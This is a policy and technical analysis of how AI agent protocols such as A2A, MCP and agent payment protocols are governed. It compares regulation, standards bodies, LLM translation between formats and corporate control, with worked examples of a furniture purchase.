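The EU has made a common format compulsory before, for chargers. In 2009 the Commission persuaded phone makers to sign a voluntary agreement, which greatly reduced the number of different chargers but let Apple keep its own connector. The EU then passed a law in 2022 that required USB-C on new phones from the end of 2024. Companies had designed USB-C through their own industry group, and the law adopted their design. (MCP's developers like to call it the USB-C of AI, though presumably they don't have this part of its history in mind.)

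A law for agents could work the same way by requiring a version of A2A that engineers had already tested. Vendors would still write the protocol, but they could no longer choose whether to use it. The comparison is weaker on maintenance, because a charging socket can stay the same for a decade, while A2A changed its message format within its first year.

China can turn a technical format into a national standard, and the standard's prefix shows how binding it is. "GB" marks a mandatory standard, which the Standardization Law reserves for matters such as health, safety and national security. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may ignore unless another law, a contract or a public tender requires it, and "GB/Z" marks a guidance document. An announcement of a Chinese national standard for agents could therefore refer to a legal duty or only a suggestion. The government's public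 register of standards shows each document's prefix and whether it is in force.

### Speed, borders and expertise

The usual objection to public control is that it is too slow. If a law in 2025 had required MCP as it then stood, companies would still have to keep features that MCP's developers have since removed. Even the Android procedure, which took less than six months, won't change most users' phones until summer 2027. The binding rule on chargers came 15 years after the voluntary agreement.

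Supporters reply that relying on ordinary competition cases can be slower. Such cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel (2026), whereas the DMA's duties apply in advance. The Autorité de la concurrence accepts that new legislation would struggle to keep up with agents, and gives this as one reason for preferring soft law. It also cites recent interim orders against Meta over rival assistants on WhatsApp as evidence that authorities can act quickly under existing law.

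An authority can also avoid freezing the technology by prescribing a result and leaving the method to the company, as the Commission did in the Android case. Wolters Kluwer observes that the April draft often required Google to provide a specific API, a documented connection that outsiders can test, while the final text often requires only access to the same function. A general rule stays current longer than a detailed one but is harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether the company has complied.

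National fragmentation harms protocols more than most products, because two agents have to follow the same rules at the same time. If France and Italy each required their own fields in an offer, the Lyon agent and the Turin agent would need software to translate between them before one could buy a chair from the other. Vendors already often launch shopping features in the United States first, partly for regulatory reasons. Some companies told the French authority that they used virtual private networks to get around the geographic restriction and test these features from Europe.

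Acting at EU level, as the French authority suggests, would avoid 27 national versions but not separate European, American and Chinese ones. NIST has made international agreement harder by describing "cementing U.S. dominance" as one of its initiative's aims, which gives other governments a reason to distrust any protocol it promotes. Supporters can answer that world trade rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments could agree on a small common core through a body such as ISO and make only that part compulsory. Supporters can also point out that private companies fragment the market even without government involvement, as the two rival shopping protocols show.

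The engineers who know most about agent protocols work for the vendors, so officials may not notice when a company describes a commercial preference as a technical necessity. Authorities have started to build their own expertise. In May 2026 the French authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, recorded which websites they relied on, and published its code and data. The Commission's engineers held many technical meetings with Google's during the Android case. But checking an assistant's answers or a phone's features is easier than designing a message format that thousands of companies can use.

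NIST has shown that a public body can produce a widely used technical standard if it lets outsiders do much of the work. In 1997 it invited cryptographers to propose a new encryption standard. They attacked each other's designs in public, and NIST chose one by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001 and now protects much of the internet's traffic. NIST also approved a method for generating random numbers that came from the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. Cryptographers warned in 2007 that it could contain a back door, but NIST didn't start to withdraw it until after the Snowden leaks of 2013. Governments that want a say in how agents identify themselves will have to persuade foreign companies that their process is as open as the 1997 encryption competition.

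## The case for leaving it to competition and translation

Foundations, standards bodies, jointly owned utilities and governments could each give the industry a common protocol. Some people oppose choosing one now because they doubt that anyone knows enough to choose well. They argue that AI markets are changing so fast that early rules could lock in a poor design. They also argue that AI models can translate between formats, so the architecture firm's purchasing agent and the furniture dealer's sales agent may not need to share one.

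### ICLE's warning about acting too early

*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), makes the economic case, which ICLE also put to the French inquiry that led to Opinion 26-A-05. ICLE is mainly concerned with integration, in which a company builds an AI assistant into a product it already owns, as Google has done with Gmail. Competition authorities fear that large companies will use integration to shut out rivals. ICLE accepts that this can happen and thinks existing competition law can deal with it. But integration can also improve a product and save its users time. It can lower prices too, because two separate companies would each add their own profit margin.

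As evidence that the market is still open, ICLE cites how quickly its leaders' positions change. In its comments to the French authority, ICLE reported that ChatGPT had about 86% of worldwide chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 but only about 65% in January 2026. Meta AI stayed below 1% despite being built into WhatsApp. These figures show that a large existing product doesn't guarantee success. However, ICLE links ChatGPT's decline to competition from Google's Gemini, so some of the traffic share moved from one very large company to another.

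ICLE warns that a company may entrench itself by unfair means if regulators wait too long, but that regulators who act too early have to predict the direction and speed of technical change, and a wrong guess could discourage better products. It therefore wants authorities to act against conduct that demonstrably excludes rivals and to avoid adding new duties in advance.

This argument is about assistants, and only part of it applies to protocols. A format that a government chose in 2026 could lack something that agents need in 2028. But ICLE also relies on network effects being weak for AI models, since one person gains little when someone else starts using the same model. Message formats have strong network effects, so while governments wait to avoid choosing badly, the market can soon lock everyone into an early design.

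### Two formats that changed in 2026

Better evidence for waiting is that in 2026 both A2A and MCP had breaking changes, which stop existing programs from working until developers update them.

In A2A version 0.3, the purchasing agent would have written the text of its acceptance like this:

```json
{"kind": "text", "text": "Black. We accept 8,400 euros."}
```

In version 1.0, the label `kind` is gone:

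```json
{"text": "Black. We accept 8,400 euros."}
```

A program that looks for `kind` to find out what it has received no longer finds it. Ghumare lists other changes, including these:

| Purpose | Earlier A2A | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a task is in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Send a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Give the agent's address in its card | A single `url` | A list, `supportedInterfaces` |

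Developers had to deal with all of these changes, though an architect would not notice them. In the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon (2026), a developer conference, two A2A maintainers called the breaking changes unavoidable. The Python library can handle both versions. The Java library's developers dropped the older version because they considered 1.0 the first "proper" release, according to Quarkus, a Java software project.

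MCP's change went deeper because it removed sessions entirely. A session let a server remember earlier calls, so an agent could put chairs in a basket with one call and pay with the next. But MCP never specified when a session began or ended. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal to remove sessions, describes how programs handled them differently as a result. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one open from launch until the user closed them, and web programs typically opened one each time a page loaded. With ChatGPT, a basket tied to the session would disappear before the agent could pay for it. In a desktop program, two unrelated conversations could fill the same basket.

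Servers can now return a basket number instead, which the agent repeats in each later call. The proposal removed sessions from the new version without a transition period. To estimate the disruption, Alexander used an AI model to classify the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the server's own code never referred to a session number. Just under 4% used sessions in a way that needed real changes, and the rest contained only routine code that developers could delete or leave to a new library. Some industries were hit harder. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that advertising technology firms had to rebuild their servers.

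For more than a year, companies understood a central feature of the industry's main tool protocol in different ways. Supporters of waiting can reasonably say that only heavy use revealed the problem, though supporters of the IETF could answer that an outside reviewer might well have asked when a session ends.

The same episode also shows that agreeing on a protocol doesn't stop it from changing. Companies had already converged on MCP, and its maintainers still removed a basic feature. Developers didn't leave, either. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that monthly downloads of the official libraries had quadrupled since the start of the year. So the changes count against writing one version of a protocol into law, but much less against having a common protocol. Breaking changes may also become rarer, since the Model Context Protocol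 project doesn't intend them to be the norm and expects developers who adopt the July version to be able to move to later ones without rewriting their basic connections.

### KQML and FIPA

The older agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, show what can go wrong with an early standard. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research effort that the US defence research agency DARPA supported from about 1990. With its verb `tell`, the dealer's agent could have reported its stock like this:

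```text
(tell :sender sales-agent :receiver purchasing-agent
      :content "40 black chairs in stock")
```

KQML defined its verbs loosely, and developers could add more. Research projects soon had their own dialects, and an agent from one project usually couldn't communicate with an agent from another.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to prevent this by giving each message type an exact definition. FIPA (2002) approved its library of message types as a standard in December of that year. It had 22 types, which would have covered the chair purchase well:

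| FIPA message type | Use in the chair purchase |
|---|---|
| Call for proposal | The purchasing agent asks for offers on 40 chairs. |
| Propose | The sales agent offers them for 8,400 euros. |
| Accept proposal | The purchasing agent takes the offer. |
| Refuse | The sales agent declines to deliver on a Sunday. |
| Failure | The sales agent reports that it tried to book a lorry and couldn't. |
| Not understood | Either agent reports that it couldn't interpret a message. |

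An inspector with FIPA records could have found every agreement by searching for one label, which A2A's free-text acceptances don't allow.

One reason industry didn't adopt FIPA's standard was that it defined message types by what an agent believed and intended. An agent could "inform" another of something only if it believed the statement and didn't think the other agent already knew it. A sales agent that repeated an agreed price for the record would have broken this rule. Outsiders also couldn't check what a program believed, so nobody could write a reliable conformance test for these definitions.

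Shared vocabulary was another problem. A FIPA message could name its ontology, a formal vocabulary that defined terms such as "chair" and "delivery". But as *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out, the name was only a label, and FIPA had no method for matching two vocabularies. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) gives the complexity of managing these vocabularies as one reason for the language's limited uptake. Labrou, Finin and Peng, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, complained that arguments over meaning had crowded out the practical problems of building agents.

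This history is a fair warning to anyone who wants to define the meaning of every message between agents today, but it isn't an example of the harm that ICLE fears. FIPA's standard was voluntary, so companies ignored it and it held nobody back. KQML shows that when developers are free to go their own way, agents from different makers can end up unable to understand each other.

Supporters of translation have a good reply to the KQML example, which is that language models can read an unfamiliar dialect, unlike the programs of the 1990s. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that MCP and A2A already depend on this ability, because their descriptions of what agents and tools can do have little formal meaning and a model has to interpret them.

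### How a model translates between formats

Oxford researchers Marro and Torr (2026) take this idea furthest. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, first posted in June 2025, they argue that AI agents make connecting two services so cheap that companies can no longer rely on closed formats to keep customers.

Suppose the dealer in Turin has an old ordering system with its own format, in which the fields have abbreviated Italian names such as `qta` and `cons`. The architecture firm's purchasing agent could connect to it as follows:

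1. A language model reads the descriptions of both formats. It works out that `qta` stands for *quantità*, the number of chairs, and that `cons` is the delivery date.
2. The model writes an adapter, a short program that converts an order from the firm's format into the dealer's.
3. The adapter handles later orders as ordinary code, without the model.
4. If the dealer has no connection for programs at all, the agent opens the dealer's website and fills in the order form as a person would.

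Agents used to be unreliable at filling in forms. Their scores on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

If translation works, a closed format loses much of its commercial value. A new competitor no longer needs weeks of engineering to connect to a large company's service, and a customer can use two services at once or switch between them. It also matters less who edits A2A, since a firm that dislikes the changes can use another protocol and translate.

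Marro and Torr call for open protocols through which agents can find each other and delegate work, and they urge researchers to join standards groups such as W3C's. They also recommend adapters between A2A, MCP and any later protocol, but more as a safeguard in case the market splits than as a replacement for a standard.

### Agora and its 100 agents

Using a language model to interpret every message is slow and expensive. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues had already proposed a way round this, called Agora, in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from a three-way trade-off. Plain language can express anything but is expensive to process. A fixed format is cheap to process but covers only a narrow subject. A rich formal vocabulary covers many subjects, but developers must program every agent to use it.

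Agora lets agents switch between these methods according to how often they need to say something:

1. Two agents that have never met begin in plain language.
2. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, they negotiate a convention and write it down in a protocol document. For the chairs, it might read: "Send the item, the quantity and the latest delivery date. The reply gives the total price in euros, including tax."
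3. Each agent's model writes ordinary code that follows the document, and this code handles later messages.
4. If the code fails or something unusual comes up, the agents go back to plain language.

An order under such a convention could look like this, with illustrative labels and ellipses for the long values:

```json
{
  "protocolHash": "...",
  "protocolSources": ["..."],
  "body": {"item": "chair-adjustable-black", "quantity": 40,
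           "deliver_by": "2027-01-15"}
}
```

The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the document's text, and it changes if anyone changes a word. The recipient can download the document from one of the listed sources, check that the fingerprint matches and see exactly which convention applies. Nobody has to approve the convention or give it a name, so Agora has no equivalent of A2A's steering committee. Someone could still gain influence by running the most popular collection of protocol documents.

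In a small test, a tour company's agent asked another agent for weather forecasts. Each exchange in plain language cost 2 cents on average. Negotiating a convention and writing the code cost 4.3 cents in total, so the convention paid for itself by the third exchange.

The larger demonstration had 100 agents, running on three AI models from different companies. Of these, 85 were assistants with requests to fulfil, and 15 offered services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food delivery. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 in model calls with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used plain language throughout. The gap widened as the agents shared more conventions. The agents also formed chains of work that no single agent had planned. For example, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked the traffic with a third agent.

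These results are encouraging for a cheap early experiment, but the conditions were easy. One team set up every agent and told it where to find the others, and no rival company had customers to protect. The researchers also compared Agora with plain language, not with a shared format that people had written in advance. Two agents that already have such a format don't need to negotiate one. Agora is most useful where no standard exists, or where the existing one leaves out something that two agents often need.

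### What a wrong translation costs

The dealer's confirmation gives a total of 8,400 euros, including 1,400 euros of tax. If an adapter copies this total into a field that the firm's accounting system reads as the price before tax, the system adds 20% and records a cost of 10,080 euros, above the firm's limit of 9,000. Both systems have worked as intended, and neither reports an error.

Marro and Torr warn of this kind of silent corruption. A model can match two fields that don't correspond or leave out an important one, and a small change to a website can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. Even a translator that handled 99.9% of fields correctly would make an error in about one order in 50, if each order had 20 fields and errors were independent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) adds that a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a test that passes today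 may fail tomorrow.

Agora's method, in which a model writes translation code once and the code then handles each message, is safer for purchases than having a model interpret every message. A mistake in the code recurs on every order, which is bad until someone notices but makes it much easier to find and fix.

Translation makes it harder to decide who should pay for a mistake. If a common standard defined `total` as including tax, the firm and the dealer could read the definition and see which of them had misused it. With translation, each used its own format correctly, and the mistake is in an adapter that an AI model wrote, perhaps while running inside a third company's product. The parties could agree in advance on who bears this risk, but two businesses whose agents have just connected probably won't have done so.

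An outsider would also need more evidence to reconstruct the sale: the original message, the translated one and the exact version of the adapter that connected them. Marro and Torr recommend that every adapter carry a version number and information about how it was made. An Agora protocol document would help because it is plain text, and the fingerprint in each message identifies which document applied. But somebody has to keep a copy of each document, and a thousand dealers could each have a different one.

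### Can a company block the translator?

Translating between formats doesn't help when a company refuses to connect. Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, so a company that lets people in can't effectively keep agents out. Many companies still try by forbidding automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. The internet services company Cloudflare has a tool, AI Labyrinth, that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of useless text.

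Blocking is easier still when agents deal directly with each other, because there may be no web page for people that an agent could use instead. The dealer's A2A server can reject any caller without a valid login. A language model that can work out what `qta` means still can't guess a well-protected password or forge a digital signature. If translation makes closed formats less effective at keeping customers, companies that want lock-in have more reason to control access instead.

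A furniture dealer has little reason to do this, since it wants orders from anyone who can pay. A marketplace with its own purchasing agent has much more reason to, because every outside agent it admits competes with that agent.

The translator's maker could also become the new gatekeeper. Marro and Torr warn that a company whose agent translates for millions of customers could bargain hard with the services it connects to, or favour those that pay it. They consider open-source agents and models the best defence, and they agree with supporters of regulation that technical tools need a legal framework. Under ICLE's approach, a dealer or a small agent developer might have to survive without access until a competition case ended.

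## Does an open licence prevent control by one company?

The Apache 2.0 licence lets a company build a business on A2A without asking Google, and nobody can revoke this permission for versions already published. Supporters of open-source foundations consider the licence one of the main protections against control by one company, while supporters of public rules expect large vendors to keep control by other means.

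The protocols that agents use to shop and pay are a good test because the financial effects make control easier to see. A company that decides which agents may pay can charge for its approval, and a seller loses a sale when a customer's agent can't pay.

### Who wrote the payment protocols and who runs them

Shopping protocols describe products, baskets and checkouts. Payment protocols cover whether an agent may pay and how the money moves. The table shows each protocol's arrangements at launch, updated for the transfers of April 2026. One of the new hosts is the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords.

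| Protocol | Who wrote it | Who hosts it | Licence | Who approves changes | Services it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | The founders, on GitHub | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI and Stripe | ChatGPT; Stripe's payment service |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with payment companies | FIDO Alliance | Apache 2.0 for Google's published text | FIDO's payments working group | Google's assistants; card payments |
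| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify, with retailers | Its own project on GitHub | Apache 2.0 | A technical council of companies, led at launch by Google and Shopify | Google Search and Gemini; Shopify's merchants |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Visa | Public specification, but Visa sets the terms for using its network | Visa | Visa cards |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google for Verifiable Intent | Mastercard for Agent Pay, FIDO for Verifiable Intent | Agent Pay is a private programme; Verifiable Intent is open source | Mastercard and FIDO respectively | Mastercard cards |
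| x402 | Coinbase | The x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Apache 2.0 | The foundation's maintainers | Stablecoins, especially USDC; Coinbase's settlement service |

Four of the six protocols in the table have the same licence but differ widely in who can change them. The licence is also a poor guide to who can trade. According to the software vendor Solenya, under ACP OpenAI displays the checkout in ChatGPT, the dealer remains the legal seller, and a payment company such as Stripe supplies a limited payment token. A rival assistant could adopt ACP for free. But a dealer that fully complies with the protocol still needs OpenAI's approval to sell in ChatGPT, and OpenAI would keep that power even if it gave ACP to a foundation.

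Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* adds that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field.

Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance working group that will develop AP2, so Google can no longer change the protocol alone (FIDO Alliance, 2026). But Google has a chair and a vice-chair in a second FIDO group, which works on how agents prove who they act for. The card networks have gained influence over a protocol that could also carry payments by methods other than cards, though chairing a group doesn't give a company a veto.

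x402 takes its name from 402, "Payment Required", a web status code that almost nobody used before. When an agent asks for some data, the server replies with a price, and the agent sends a signed payment and gets the data. Payments usually use stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. The text doesn't require a particular token, but the original payment method relied on a function built into USDC, from which Coinbase earns income. Coinbase also ran the first major service for checking and settling the payments. A company can thus gain an advantage from early technical choices without writing its own name into the rules.

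### How a signature ties consent to a purchase

A login identifies the program that is calling, but doesn't show whether its user agreed to a particular purchase. AP2 records that consent in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. The signer's device creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that text.

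A user who is present can look at the finished basket and sign for it. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 of AP2 added "human not present" payments, in which the agent follows buying instructions that the user approved in advance. PaymentsJournal gives the example of an agent buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

Suppose the office manager of the architecture firm wants the agent to buy the 40 chairs as soon as the dealer has them in stock. This simplified mandate has illustrative field names, and ellipses replace the keys and signatures.

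```json
{
  "buyer": "Linden Architects",
  "item": "office chair with adjustable arms",
  "max_quantity": 40,
  "max_total": {"amount": 9000, "currency": "EUR", "tax": "included"},
  "deliver_by": "2027-01-15",
  "expires": "2026-12-20T18:00:00Z",
  "agent_key": "...",
  "buyer_signature": "..."
}
```

The purchase then works as follows:

1. The manager reads these terms on a phone and approves them with a fingerprint. The phone signs the mandate, which includes the purchasing agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.
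2. Two days later the chairs arrive in stock. The dealer's agent prepares a basket of 40 black chairs for 8,400 euros including tax, and signs it. The dealer can't later deny having offered this price.
3. The purchasing agent compares the basket with the mandate. It calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of each and signs the two hashes together. This signature ties the manager's general permission to one particular basket.
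4. The payment company checks all three signatures. It also checks that 8,400 is no more than 9,000, that the quantity and delivery date fit, and that the mandate hasn't expired. If everything matches, it approves the payment.

If someone changed the price to 8,900 euros after step 3, the total would still be under the limit. But the basket's hash would no longer match the one the agent signed, and the payment company would reject it.

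Signatures alone can't stop the agent from using the mandate twice. Two baskets at 8,400 euros each would separately pass every check in step 4, though together they would cost 16,800 euros, so somebody has to keep a list of used mandates. The checks also work only on terms a computer can compare. If the manager asked for "comfortable" chairs, the bank couldn't tell whether the agent had obeyed.

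If the dealer saw the 9,000-euro limit, its agent might raise the price to match. Verifiable Intent prevents this with selective disclosure. The manager's phone signs a separate hash for each sensitive term, and each party receives only the terms it needs. The dealer can then check that the firm authorised a purchase without learning its budget. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* calls the result a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised. The signatures do expose any alteration, but they don't stop someone from deleting the whole record.

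Anyone can write software that produces a mandate, because the format is public. But a valid signature leads to a payment only if the payment company trusts the key behind it. The company therefore needs rules on which phones, wallets and agents may have trusted keys, and on who pays when a trusted agent makes a mistake. In *The Protocol wars*, the newsletter writer hectormart calls the payment protocols governance frameworks for this reason. The card network can still set the conditions for accepting a mandate, even though the format has an open licence.

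### Google Talk and XMPP

A company can leave an open standard after its rivals have come to rely on it, as Google did with the chat protocol XMPP. XMPP, which began in 1999 as Jabber, let a user of one company's chat server write to a user of another's, as email does. The IETF published it as a standard in 2004. Google Talk launched on XMPP in August 2005, and in January 2006 Google connected it to other XMPP servers, so people on small servers could reach Google's users without joining Google.

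In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, which replaced Talk and couldn't exchange messages with other companies' servers. The old Talk connection stayed up for a while, but in 2014 many XMPP operators began to require encryption between servers. Google's servers didn't support it, so those links failed. Google shut down what was left of Talk in June 2022.

Google stopped connecting to other XMPP servers, and it could do so without changing the standard or persuading the IETF. In a network of 100 people, 90 of them on Google, a Google user loses at most 10 contacts when Google leaves, while someone on a small server can lose 90. The small servers still had every right to use XMPP, but they could no longer reach most of the people they had used it to contact.

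Google had reasons other than lock-in for closing its connections to other chat servers. Few large companies had connected their own services, spammers were abusing the open connections, and XMPP worked poorly on phones at the time. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft had connected its users to Google's without allowing the reverse. Some of these reasons were fair, but people on small servers still lost their contacts who used Google.

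Gmail, by contrast, became very large and still exchanges mail with other providers, probably because its users need to reach banks, employers and shops that use them. Similarly, a vendor whose purchasing agents need thousands of independent dealers would hurt its own customers by dropping A2A. The harm would be much smaller if the vendor's own marketplace already had enough dealers.

This case is awkward for supporters of both formal standards bodies and foundations. XMPP had an open procedure and many independent programs, but neither obliged Google to keep using it.

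### Extensions, directories and certificates

A company can also keep using a protocol while controlling the parts around it. Private extensions often begin with a real need. The cloud data company Eon put three of its specialist agents behind A2A. Its account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

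Eon would choose A2A again, but every company with the same problem has to invent its own fields or copy someone else's. If most copied one large cloud provider, that provider would in practice control a part of A2A that the steering committee had never approved. Private additions to shared formats also featured in the competition cases against Microsoft.

American Express supports FIDO's work but is also developing its own kit for purchases by agents. It may have technical reasons, since it issues cards and signs up shops as well as running a card network. A shop could still end up supporting both the FIDO standard and the American Express kit to serve the same customer.

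Directories are still open to competition. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) concluded that agent discovery had not settled on one protocol by April, though its publisher, Agent Community, maintains one of the contenders. Branscombe notes that large software vendors have experience running directories and an obvious interest in defining them for agents.

The default matters most, because many businesses will keep whichever directory comes with their agent software. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. Fifty-three named OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic. If each of these three vendors set a default directory, those defaults would reach 68% of the companies surveyed. However, the sample is small, and the survey didn't cover directories.

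The FIDO Alliance certifies products as well as writing specifications. A single certificate accepted by Visa, Mastercard and the banks would save a small agent developer from seeking approval from each. But certification could seriously hurt the same developer if the test cost too much or if the certifier took far longer to admit newcomers than its founders. The licence has no terms on certification fees or waiting times.

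### The data behind the protocol

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues mainly that even with the right protocol, an agent still needs something useful to connect to. The paper strongly favours open protocols and considers MCP a good one. Its concern is "context", the data about a user and a project that makes an AI application useful. More use produces more context, which improves the results and attracts more users. If customers can't take their context with them, they have to start again without it when they switch to another assistant.

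MCP usually works as an adapter on top of a service's API, the connection it offers to other programs, and the service's owner decides what the API exposes. Moure and colleagues therefore want agents to have both read and write access. Read access would let the architecture firm's agent see the firm's past furniture orders in a marketplace account, and write access would let it place a new order there. If the marketplace grants only read access, the agent can recommend chairs but not buy them, however open the protocol is.

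Several companies have restricted access to their interfaces or data. Reddit, Twitter and Meta closed interfaces or began charging for them. Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion limited the access of Glean, a company whose software searches a business's data, while launching products that competed with it. Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot but offered outsiders no way to fetch the full profile. In August 2025, OpenAI didn't let developers retrieve ChatGPT's memories of a user, even when the user agreed.

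The restrictions on Glean are the strongest evidence of these because they coincided with the launch of rival products. The others could partly reflect cost or privacy. Anthropic, which created MCP, also temporarily cut the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. That decision concerned an AI model, not MCP, but it showed that a company can support an open protocol and still refuse to supply a competitor.

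An interface may also be missing because nobody has built it. *AI Agents has 1,016 providers* (2026), from the API directory APIs.io, puts 417 of the 1,016 companies in its AI agents category in the lowest band for agent readiness. Since these companies are listed as AI agent providers themselves, their low ratings probably reflect unfinished work more than a wish to exclude anyone.

Moure and colleagues propose that the EU's designated gatekeepers and the major AI companies give approved developers free access to users' data, with each user's consent. AI applications would also make their memories portable, perhaps through a standard MCP format. The precedent is in banking, where EU law requires banks to let licensed companies read account data and start payments when the customer agrees. In the United States, an industry group developed a common format with 660 data elements, but it only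 covers reading account data.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has objected that intermediaries create security risks and strain the banks' systems. According to the proposal, accreditation, limits on the number of requests and clear liability rules can deal with this. The proposal acknowledges that it is harder to handle the records held by AI assistants, which vary far more than bank accounts. Besides facts as definite as the amount and date of a payment, an assistant's memory may contain guesses, such as that its user prefers grey chairs.

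They also concede that access doesn't guarantee competition. Anyone could build an email service or a browser on open protocols, yet Google came to lead both markets, which they attribute to better products and the links between those products. MCP could strengthen the largest chatbots, which become more useful with every new connection. So the paper's case that an open protocol is insufficient is stronger than its case that open interfaces would be enough.

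### Counting cards, stars and messages

Control over A2A matters more if many companies depend on it, but the available counts of its use measure quite different things.

| Count | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms using A2A, November 2026 | 5 of 22 | Companies, whatever their size |
| Companies with an A2A Agent Card, undated | 421, of which 258 passed the format checks | Published descriptions of agents |
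| Agent Cards that passed, November 2026 | 934 | Published descriptions of agents |
| A2A's GitHub stars, February 2026 | About 21,900, roughly 40% of MCP's total | Developers' interest |
| MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users, August 2026 | 98 times January's level | Actual use of MCP |

The first figure, 23%, comes from Rijo, who counted companies rather than messages or customers. It depends heavily on which 22 firms are on the list and what counts as use. One firm might publish an Agent Card, another might sell software that can call A2A agents, and a third might handle customers' orders through A2A every day. With so few firms, two more adopters would raise the share to 32%. The figure is a useful check on the 150 declared supporters but a poor estimate for the whole industry.

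*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, by APIs.io, used a more transparent method. It looked for a card at the standard address on each company's website and checked the card's structure. It concluded that most published cards "are not A2A", but by its own figures 61% passed. One of its checks also looks wrong, because it fails cards for using the field `supportedInterfaces`, which is the correct name in A2A 1.0. The furniture dealer's card would have failed too. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A is now wrong at the level of individual fields, which may explain the faulty check and some of the faulty cards.

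The figure of 934 comes from Lane's *Perplexity Points Agents At Its Docs. How OpenAI And Anthropic Compare* (2026). Even a correct card may not lead to a working agent. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, Lane finds that most of the companies examined so far had a card with one generic skill, which sends the caller to the company's documentation. The service that hosts the documentation supplies these cards, so some companies may hardly have noticed theirs.

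Announcements are even less reliable. Chen, in *Google Just Put 60 Payment Companies Behind a Crypto-Native Agent Rail*, describes 60 organisations as backing a payment method based on x402, but they had backed AP2, in which x402 is only one of the ways to pay. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared stars, software downloads and programming activity on 19 November and found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used. In agent identity, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth had the most downloads, though it shows only which agent is calling, not whom it acts for. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in the gap he describes, but the download figures don't depend on his opinion.

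The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) provides some evidence of MCP's use, reporting that tool calls by ChatGPT users more than doubled in August. A2A has no central operator that could count its messages in the same way.

Low use of A2A isn't evidence that Google controls it. According to Turing Post, A2A started slowly because many developers were still building single agents and didn't yet need to connect several, and because some were tired of new standards.

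### How to recognise capture

A company has captured a protocol if it can impose changes or conditions that most other users oppose, and those users can't realistically leave. A large market share doesn't prove capture, because customers may prefer the product. A founder's seat on a committee doesn't prove it either, though the committee is a place to look for evidence.

| Where to look | Evidence of capture | Evidence against it |
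|---|---|---|
| Changes to the text | The founder's proposals pass while equally good ones from rivals stall. | The founder loses votes on things it cares about and still builds the result. |
| Timing | The founder's products support new features before rivals can read the text. | Every vendor gets the final text and the tests at the same time. |
| Extensions | Large buyers require an extension that only one company can change. | Several vendors build the same extension and share its maintenance. |
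| Directories | The owner's partners rank first without a better price or service. | Dealers get orders through several directories. |
| Certification | Rivals wait longer or fail more often with comparable products. | The certifier gives reasons, and someone independent hears appeals. |
| Leaving | A company that switches protocols loses most of its customers. | A company switches and keeps most of its trade. |

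Some of these tests are easy to run. To check a directory, a researcher could list two dealers that offer the same chairs, price and delivery date, but only one of the dealers would use the directory owner's payment service. The researcher would then send 1,000 requests for chairs, swapping the dealers' names and the order of listing at random. Without favouritism, each dealer should come first about 500 times. If the requests were independent, the dealer using the owner's payment service would come first more than 532 times by chance in only about one in 40 such tests.

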